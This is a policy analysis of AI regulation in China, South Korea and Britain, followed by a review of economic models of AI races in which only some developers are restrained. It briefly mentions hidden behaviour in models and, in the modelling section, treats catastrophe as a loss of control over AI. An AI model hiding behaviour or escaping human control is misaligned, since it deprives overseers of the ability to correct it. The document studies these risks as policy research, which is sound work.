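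The comparison is imperfect because DoorDash's six months applied to its most entangled model, and a company can usually replace a model by changing software, without physical work on masts. Hidden behaviour in a model is a real risk but hard to test for. The chairs' concern about prices is easier to support. The chairs report that Chinese developers are making heavy losses while receiving state funds and subsidised computing power, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

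Falling behind in this way has little to do with AI laws. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, good enough and free to modify, and the House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though it cost 41 percent more on the worst one. American developers mostly keep their best models closed because they earn money by selling access. SB 53 doesn't forbid them to publish weights, and repealing it wouldn't give them a reason to.

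Chinese rules don't hinder this expansion. The CAC's tests are meant to keep unwelcome answers from people in China, and they don't cover an engineer in San Francisco who downloads Qwen.

### Did the rules hold China back?

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and its developers have stayed close to the frontier. This disproves the strongest version of the falling-behind argument, that a country can't compete if it requires approval before release. The rules may still have held Chinese developers back, but nobody knows how they would have done without them.

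There is some evidence that regulation did hold China back. In 2023, while ChatGPT was collecting users and revenue, Baidu could show its chatbot only to invited users. Content rules also take up engineers' time, and uncertainty about what officials will object to may discourage cautious companies more than any written requirement does. Beijing had also frightened investors with a crackdown on large technology companies that began in late 2020, when it blocked the payments firm Ant from selling shares, and later included an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi. Private investment in Chinese AI in 2024 was less than a tenth of the American figure. But the crackdown concerned finance, data and market power, so it is evidence about Chinese regulation in general and only weak evidence about the AI rules.

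Chinese developers blame chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In 2026, China Daily quoted Chinese experts who listed high-end chips, incompatible domestic software and a shortage of original breakthroughs as the main weaknesses. They didn't mention regulation, but this is weak evidence that it isn't a problem, because a state newspaper is unlikely to print complaints about the CAC. Liang's remark is better evidence, since American export controls are difficult for him to overcome and he could easily have blamed a lack of funding instead.

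One could also compare Chinese companies with each other. If registration were a serious burden, companies that depend on the Chinese public should have fallen behind those that publish models for the world. Baidu, one of the first to win approval, did lose ground to DeepSeek, which focused more on research than on its chatbot. But Alibaba and Moonshot also serve the Chinese public, and both are near the front. Subsidies complicate the comparison, because the state may be compensating some companies for the cost of its rules.

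The evidence therefore favors the first reading. The rules probably held Chinese developers back somewhat in 2023 and little since, and the shortage of chips has held them back far more. For American lawmakers, this is an argument for rules that apply when a company releases a model to the public, not while it develops one. It doesn't show that limits on development would do as little harm, because China hasn't tried them. If the life-cycle standards that the planning agency promised cover training, Chinese developers will face such limits for the first time.

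## South Korea and the United Kingdom: one legislated, one waited

South Korea and the United Kingdom both have strong researchers and wealthy customers, but neither has a domestically owned frontier developer. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024. That year, the British government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced one by December 2026.

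### What South Korea's AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed by 260 votes to 1 and took effect on 22 January 2026. That made South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026).

Much of the act is industrial policy. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm that took part in discussions on the act, describes it as combining government support for AI development with duties on providers. The state can pay for research, training data and data centres, and help small firms adopt AI. Since 21 July 2026, an amendment has also required public bodies to give AI products priority consideration, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

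The duties depend on what a company offers:

- **Generative AI:** providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces.
- **High-impact AI:** companies that use AI in fields such as health care, hiring, lending, energy and transport must manage its risks, explain its results as far as they can, put people in charge of oversight and keep records. A company that isn't sure whether its system counts can ask the science ministry.
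- **Very large models:** developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor safety incidents. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same as California's, and adds further tests of how advanced and how risky the model is.

Korean developers were far below that threshold when the law took effect. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the largest Korean models at the time, activates 33 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens:

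6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a fiftieth of the threshold, so the safety duties could at first apply only to foreign developers, the opposite of what the falling-behind argument implies.

The act is a market-access rule. It covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if it has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), sales in Korea of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users there. This requirement applies to OpenAI and Google, The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* reports. The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports, which gives officials a contact who is subject to Korean law.

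The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. The EU's maximum fine for Alphabet under its rules for general-purpose models is more than half a million times larger. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists four grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. Neglecting the risks of a high-impact system isn't on the list, so the ministry could fine a company for that only if it ignored an order to fix the problem.

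The ministry's power to suspend a service that endangers safety is a much stronger threat to a company with a million Korean users. But nobody knows how readily officials would use it, because they are giving companies a grace period of at least a year in which they generally won't investigate or impose fines. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents saying the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium." The government also renamed the law's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which IAPP takes as a sign that the government cares more about growth than oversight.

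### How companies and legislators responded

When Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, only 2 percent had a proper compliance plan. Its co-head told Reuters that some founders resented having to go first.

The government opened a support desk for companies. By the end of March 2026, weekly enquiries had fallen to about a third of their earlier level, according to ZDNet Korea. Companies may have found the rules easier than they feared, or they may have stopped worrying once they knew no fines were coming. In July, Edaily reported that industry was still uneasy about how officials would decide which systems are high-impact.

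Large Korean developers didn't visibly slow down. SK Telecom and LG both released their largest models within weeks of the law taking effect, as part of a state competition that gives the winners chips and data. That support is probably worth far more to them than the cost of complying with the law.

The clearest reaction from a foreign company was favourable. In October 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called the Korean law a useful reference for other countries because the government had spent the first year on guidance instead of punishment (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS also warned that companies invest less in AI when every country has different rules. Its praise is weak evidence that the law is harmless, because AWS was praising the decision not to enforce it yet.

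Members of parliament began proposing changes to the law almost immediately, some to tighten it and others to loosen it. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and supervise models that endanger national security. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. Other bills would ease the burden on industry, for example by dropping the labelling requirement for pictures in which AI only corrected the colours, or by stating that companies may train on data that isn't personal.

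The science ministry aimed to pursue its own changes to the act in the last quarter of the year. It set up a 50-member group in March with separate panels for academics, industry and civil society, and in September a smaller team began to turn the group's ideas into legal text. The team may draft two versions of a clause where the panels disagree sharply, according to 이 (2026) in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. In November the National AI Strategy Committee approved a framework for future AI legislation that gives the Basic Act priority, according to 박 (2026) in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Legislators therefore seem more likely to rework the act than to abandon it.

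### Britain's missing bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided in 2023 to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Its white paper said specific rules for models like ChatGPT would be premature and could stifle innovation. Labour criticised this as inaction. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and after it won the election, the King's Speech repeated the promise in vaguer terms.

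No bill followed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests that ministers feared losing investment from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation and called for some humility. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers originally planned a short bill requiring developers to submit large models for testing. They had held it back because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried that any regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They then decided to write a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant at least another year's delay.

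In July 2025, a member of parliament asked whether the UK government would give its AI Security Institute legal powers. The minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

Pressure for a law grew after the laboratory incidents of summer 2026, one of which occurred at the institute. On 7 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the risks cross borders and "no country can address them alone". In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), he announced no AI bill but listed other measures, including £115 million for work on biological risks and a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI and a single regulator with the power to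 enforce it, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

Narayan didn't rule out a law. He wrote to another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But at the Labour conference that month he said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

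Britain's reluctance to pass an AI law hasn't made it an easy place to develop AI. If Narayan is right about copyright, Britain has chosen the most self-defeating kind of rule, a location rule that holds back only British developers and doesn't protect people in Britain from a dangerous model trained elsewhere. EU law, by contrast, lets companies copy works for training unless the owners object.

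*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The addition would do much of what was intended by the short bill that ministers had shelved in 2025.

A dedicated AI bill remains further off. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer, indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). He wants to negotiate these principles, as a "Manchester Compact", while Britain presides over the G20 in 2027. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said in a television interview that laws to slow AI development would cut Britain off from frontier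 models and damage the economy (Mills, *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models*, 2026).

### Testing models without a legal right to them

Britain has the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, instead of a law. The government gave it £100 million, far more than its American and European counterparts had, and hired researchers from the leading labs. Developers let the institute test their models before release because it does the work quickly and well.

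Narayan defended this arrangement in July 2026 in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that as far as he knew, no other country had obtained such access by law. He concluded that anyone who wants to replace the voluntary system should first show that a law would work as well.

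The comparison with the EU supports him, because the British institute had results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the EU was still asking for access and had to wait until June. But Canada and Japan also have safety institutes and no binding law on frontier models, and by Narayan's account they don't have the access Britain has. Expertise and money seem to matter more than the absence of a law.

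Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, doubted that the access was good enough. He pointed out that the institute hadn't been able to verify the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models for lack of time. Narayan disputed the criticism and offered to show the committee more of the institute's work. But he called Britain's access "very tenuous", and accepted that the country's lack of leading companies limits what its government can do.

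Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic hadn't offered the institute access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Britain had avoided regulating partly to keep developers cooperative. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's earlier access as a form of patronage that depended on American companies and, officials now suspect, on the American government. The institute did still get access to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published tests of it in December.

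In November, the renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), finds that the government has no power to demand access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. The government also can't act if its own testers think a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. This last gap is the most serious, because better expertise can't close it. Even if the institute is the first to find a flaw, it can only ask the developer to fix it.

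Even a statute would have trouble reaching models that developers don't release, as the EU's AI Act does.

### Did waiting bring an advantage?

If avoiding regulation helps a country attract AI companies, Britain should have pulled ahead of France and Germany once the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024. Stanford University's AI Index covers the year before and the year in which that happened:

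| | Private AI investment, 2023 | Private AI investment, 2024 | Notable models, 2023 | Notable models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.8 billion | $4.5 billion | 4 | 0 |
| France | $1.7 billion | $2.6 billion | 8 | 3 |
| Germany | $1.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 5 | 0 |
| South Korea | $1.4 billion | $1.3 billion | 0 | 1 |

Britain attracted the most investment in both years, but its lead over the two EU countries didn't grow. It attracted slightly more than France and Germany combined in 2023 and slightly less in 2024. French investment grew by more than half and British investment by about a fifth. The model counts are too small to show much, and they include Google DeepMind's models under the United States.

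The method economists used to study the GDPR can be applied here by subtracting Britain's change in investment from an EU country's. Investment rose by $0.7 billion in Britain, $0.9 billion in France and $0.1 billion in Germany. By this measure, the Act appears to have raised investment by $0.2 billion in France and lowered it by $0.6 billion in Germany. Since the same law applies in both countries, most of the difference must come from something else.

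A few large deals explain much of it. Wayve, a London company that makes software for self-driving cars, raised $1.05 billion in May 2024. Without that deal, British investment would have fallen.

Later evidence doesn't show EU countries losing their AI companies either. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, chose Paris for his new company, AMI Labs. The German image-model developer Black Forest Labs launched on the day the Act entered into force. In Britain, Stanford counted 116 newly funded AI companies in 2024, up from 104 in 2023, a slower increase than in the United States.

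Computing capacity is harder to compare because governments mostly announce plans:

- **United Kingdom:** Narayan told the committee that he had negotiated 100,000 advanced chips, which he called the largest deployment in Europe, and that special zones for data centres had drawn more than £28 billion of private investment.
- **France:** President Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI infrastructure in February 2025.
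- **Germany:** the JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 advanced chips.
- **South Korea:** Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips, ten months after the AI Basic Act passed.

These figures include both finished machines and promises, so they can't be used to rank the four countries. But they make it hard to argue that passing an AI law scares off data centre investors. Nvidia promised South Korea more than twice as many chips as Narayan secured for Britain, although South Korea has the smaller economy.

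Even better data couldn't isolate the effect of the law. British companies that sell in the EU have to follow the EU's AI Act, so Britain isn't an unregulated comparison group. Investors had known since 2021 that the EU Act was coming, and from 2024 they could expect a British bill too, so they may have changed their plans long before any duty applied. The countries also differ in energy prices, subsidies and existing industries. South Korea's memory-chip makers, for example, would have profited from the AI boom under any law.

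The two policies also differ less in practice than on paper. South Korea has suspended the fines under its AI law, and Britain, which has no such law, has proposed powers to inspect AI companies. By December 2026, neither country had forced a frontier developer to do anything, so South Korea can hardly have suffered much that Britain avoided by waiting.

### Regulating without a frontier developer

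British ministers' stronger argument, compared with the one about investment, is that a country without leading developers gains little safety by regulating alone, because the most dangerous work takes place in laboratories outside its jurisdiction. Narayan told the committee that Britain can't stop Chinese developers from releasing capable models, many of which anyone can download. If it regulates alone, Britain also risks losing access to the models its businesses, hospitals and cyber defenders need.

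The size of the market determines how serious that risk is. Under the assumptions used earlier for Alphabet and the EU, Gemini earns $13 billion a year worldwide and compliance costs $100 million a year. Suppose that Britain provides 4 percent of Gemini's profit and South Korea 2 percent, a little more than their shares of the world economy. A delay costs Google profit in its other markets, which earn $10.4 billion a year in the EU's case and more in the other two:

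| Market | Yearly profit there, after compliance | Delay per year in all other markets that would make leaving worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $2.5 billion | Almost 3 months |
| United Kingdom | $420 million | 12 days |
| South Korea | $160 million | 5 days |

A British rule that held up Gemini everywhere for two weeks a year would give Google a reason to leave, though Google would more likely launch later in Britain than elsewhere, as it did with Bard in the EU. Britain has much less bargaining power than the EU, and Reynolds is probably right that Britain would lose access if it tried to slow frontier development by itself.

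But few of the measures that the committees want would slow development. If Britain asked for the same safety framework and incident reports that developers already prepare for California and the EU, complying would cost almost nothing extra, and no company would give up $420 million a year to avoid it. A smaller country can therefore regulate fairly safely as long as it copies a larger one. But it then adds little to what the larger one has already achieved, apart from its own right to see the reports and act on them.

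A country can also protect its residents with rules that apply wherever a model was built. A hospital or employer that uses AI in Leeds or Busan can't move abroad to avoid a duty to explain its decisions, and labelling rules apply to whatever people see on local services. South Korea requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, whom officials can question when a chatbot causes harm. These rules don't prevent a Californian laboratory from losing control of a model, but most complaints to courts and regulators will concern more ordinary harms.

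The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that people won't adopt AI unless they trust it, so safeguards would help the economy. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. It also hopes that Britain can sell its skill in testing AI to other countries. The effect of trust on adoption is plausible but hard to measure, and American companies have adopted cheap Chinese models despite official warnings about them.

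The reply is best supported on expertise. Britain's institute gained access to models that larger economies couldn't get, and its tests help the country's cyber defenders prepare for attacks. A legal right of access would be of little use without people who know what to look for. But Britain could keep the institute and also give it legal powers to use when a developer stops cooperating, as the October proposal might do.

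Japan has taken a third course with an AI law, fully in force since September 2025, that aims to promote innovation while dealing with risks. The Cabinet Office justifies the law partly by saying that the country lags in developing and using AI. The law has no fines and relies on companies to cooperate, so developers have little reason to leave, but officials have little power over a company that refuses.

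## Models of a race in which only some developers are restrained

The laws in force mostly require developers to test their AI models and disclose the results. None limits how fast a developer may advance, so experience with these laws can't show what would happen if such a limit applied to only some developers. Economists and other researchers have tried to work this out with formal models. The inputs, including the probability of a catastrophe, are judgments chosen for illustration, so the results are not forecasts. The models help identify which assumptions an argument about one-sided restraint depends on.

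### When safety is a handicap

The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

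A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

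s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. It rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and it falls as µ grows because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

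| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous, except in some cases where capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, for example, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

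All the teams in this model choose their safety levels freely, but a one-sided rule can be added by fixing one team's safety at 1. With three teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of one third when there is no rule, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent. When one team is restrained, each free team wins with probability 1/2 − s³/6, where s is the free teams' safety level. In equilibrium, each sets its safety equal to that probability, about 0.48. The free teams take more care because one rival is handicapped, and the risk falls to 50 percent. This is a quarter of the reduction from binding all three teams, and the restrained team's chance of winning drops from 33 percent to 4 percent.

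Restraining one team works much better when there are only two. The risk falls from 50 percent to 12 percent, and the restrained team still wins a third of the time.

### How compute turns into speed and danger

In that model, teams choose only how much safety to give up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), adds time, which makes it possible to estimate how many months of delay a rule causes. Three equal labs each divide their compute among serving customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The race begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which is somewhat beyond AGI. Gan calls this interval the takeoff period.

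In this model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles the pace of progress, but stronger AI systems also speed up research, making it ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff period. Progress therefore comes late. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and a lab needs the first 15 to get halfway.

A catastrophe here means a loss of control over AI or a comparable failure. Its probability per month, the hazard, is

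(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of having a model of a given capability at all, and k × speed is the danger of moving to a stronger model that nobody understands yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute cuts the later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing down gives labs more time to learn before each step but also exposes them to danger for longer.

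Two forces push each of the three labs to go faster than they would jointly choose. One is a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever finishes first, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The other is that a catastrophe destroys every lab's business, whoever causes it, so each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

Gan combines them in a hurdle, the drop in cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up) that makes one more month of delay worthwhile. If all the labs move together, the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent a month. For a lab racing two others the hurdle is

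3 × 0.25% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

The factor of 3 arises because a racing lab ignores two thirds of the danger, and the 7.5 percent comes from the prize. To accept a month of delay, a racing lab therefore needs it to add 33 times as much safety as the labs would require if they decided together.

| | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
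| Three labs, prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, without limiting research, reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. Labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and the risk is still 53.6 percent. Combining the same requirement with a common limit on research lowers the risk to 4.1 percent.

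The 69-month figure is not a recommendation, because the common rule maximises only the labs' joint payoff. That payoff excludes the labs' revenue from customers during the race and everything the public gains from better AI or loses in a catastrophe.

### One lab's restraint

Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The delays and chances of winning below follow from the model's formulas:

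| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab finishes behind rivals by | Its chance of the prize | Risk if only it slows | Risk if all three do | Share of the reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 49 months | 1% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 14 months | 14% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 10 months | 19% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Restraining one lab achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab, and the restrained lab loses most of its chance of winning. That fraction is close to the 25 percent in the three-team version of Armstrong's model, although the two models have little in common beyond three equal competitors.

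The rivals slow down somewhat, contrary to a common fear that they would speed up, but this result depends on the size of the prize. When the restraint is small, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, and speed up if the prize is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so the model gives little reason to count on rivals to slow down.

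*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), reaches a more hopeful result about restraint by a single firm. In its model, firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, the others slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off, according to a summary from the researchers' university, UChicago Harris (2026). A binding law is one way to make such a commitment credible, since a company can't repeal a law the way it can abandon a voluntary pledge.

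In the model, risk also rises as the same resources are spread over more firms. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway. This gives a company a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. The case for chip restrictions is complicated because more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but can lower the risk when there are few competitors, since firms spend some of them on safety.

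Gan's results on the number of labs are similar. Two labs would spend 11 percent of compute on research and run a 53 percent risk, while four labs would spend as much as they could and run an 81 percent risk.

### Cheap rules and speed limits

The laws in force take a little staff and compute. A speed limit takes much more, and Gan's formula for the arrival date shows how different the effects are. If a lab spends x percent of its compute on research, the takeoff period in months is

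T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

The square root appears because research has diminishing returns. The 12 is there because the labs' capacity for research doubles every 12 months, and 1.83 is 2^(18/12) − 1, which makes the formula give 18 months at the racing share of 50 percent. If a rule halves research to 25 percent, √(50/25) is 1.41, and

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × 1.41) = 12 × log₂(3.59) ≈ 22.1 months

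Halving research delays the lab by about four months rather than another 18, because the slower lab reaches each later stage with more compute than it would have had at full speed.

| Research share | Takeoff period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 months | none |
| 49% | 18.1 months | 3 days |
| 45% | 18.6 months | 18 days |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 28.2 months | 10 months |
| 5% | 33.1 months | 15 months |

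If a lab cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 49 percent, it loses a fiftieth of its research compute, which is about the burden that Scott Alexander estimated for American safety laws. This delays the lab by about three days. Even if progress were fully proportional to research compute and compute stopped growing, the delay would be 11 days. The premise that a rule slows developers appreciably is therefore false for rules that impose so small a burden.

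But a three-day delay also does almost nothing for safety. If all three labs made that cut, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 74.8 percent. If they moved the same compute into safety research, it would fall by more than 2 percentage points, provided they didn't respond by racing harder. A rule that delays developers so little can still be worth having because of what it makes them learn or fix, but the delay itself is hardly a reason to adopt it.

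The falling-behind argument is much stronger when the rule is a real speed limit. Chinese models have trailed American ones by between 4 and 14 months. If a rival outside the rule finishes eight months after the leader would have finished at full speed, the leader loses its lead once the rule pushes the leader's research below about 14 percent of its compute. A four-month lead is lost at about 25 percent, and a 14-month lead at about 6 percent.

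### From labs to countries

Gan's figure of 27 percent doesn't carry over directly to regional rules, because a jurisdiction isn't a single lab. An American law would be a common rule for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the danger would come from a rival abroad. A market-access rule could also bind that rival if it wanted customers in the regulated market. A British rule that covered only work done in Britain might restrain none of the leaders if Google moved DeepMind's research elsewhere.

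The three labs in the model also start level and learn nothing from one another, while Chinese developers are behind, have less compute and train partly on American models' output. Copying changes the labs' incentives. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and each would increase the others' danger along with its own, so they would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-weight releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave much research secret.

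Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper, replaces the equal labs with a leading country and a follower. The follower advances at a speed a through its own research, and also closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month by copying. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

Copying slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. Applied to the eight-month American lead that CAISI measured, the formula gives:

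| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Time a halted leader stays ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Half | 11 months |
| Four fifths | 16 months |

Nobody has measured well which of these rows fits China. In Gan's fuller version, research speeds up over time. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 percent of its progress from copying, and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

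### A leader that slows alone

The companion paper also tests rules that bind the leading country while the follower keeps racing. The results depend heavily on what happens after one country finishes. That country's AI might end the danger by protecting the world from the other country's mistakes, or the follower might carry on and remain dangerous.

| Rule on the leader only | Probability of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | If the follower's danger continues |
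|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, research and safety compute moved to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of compute on safety, no limit on research | 57% | 99% |
| Researchers must use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on the risk in any month | 97% | 99% |

In the middle column, a 12-month pause by both countries would leave a risk of 27 percent. The leader's pause alone achieves 96 percent of that reduction in risk, compared with 27 percent for one-sided restraint among three equal labs. Most of the danger in this scenario comes from the leader, and its head start lets it pause for a year without losing first place. The leader can't pause for longer on its own, but a joint pause of 24 months would cut the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to 2.3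 percent.

A badly designed one-sided rule can raise total risk above that of an unrestricted race. The risk ceiling and the requirement to use older models both have this effect. They reduce the danger from the leader's own AI if one ignores the follower, but they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up at that stage. Some bills in Congress would let officials hold back only the most dangerous models, which might cause the same late delay. Limits that spread the delay over the whole period avoid the problem.

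Slowing too much also raises the risk. The leader must keep at least 0.85 percent of its compute on research to stay ahead until it finishes. At that share, with the usual 5 percent on safety, it finishes in 47 months, just before the follower, but the total risk is still 72 percent because the follower runs its own dangerous programme throughout. On the same terms, the constant share with the lowest risk is 2.5 percent, which leaves a risk of 57 percent.

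### Whether rivals would restrain themselves

A foreign rival can choose restraint even if no law requires it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between normal development and a faster, riskier kind. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk exceeds the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Neither country can escape a bad race by changing course alone.

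In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two players, normally firms, can change speed at any time. A safety line rises steadily at a speed g, slower than a firm at full speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm is above it. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

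- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × α, both racing and keeping to the safety line are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g) × α, keeping to the line is an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off staying within the limit. But in one worked example, a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5 percent of its payoff by slowing down for a while against a rival that always races. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. At a high enough hazard, even a firm facing such a rival gains by slowing down for a while.

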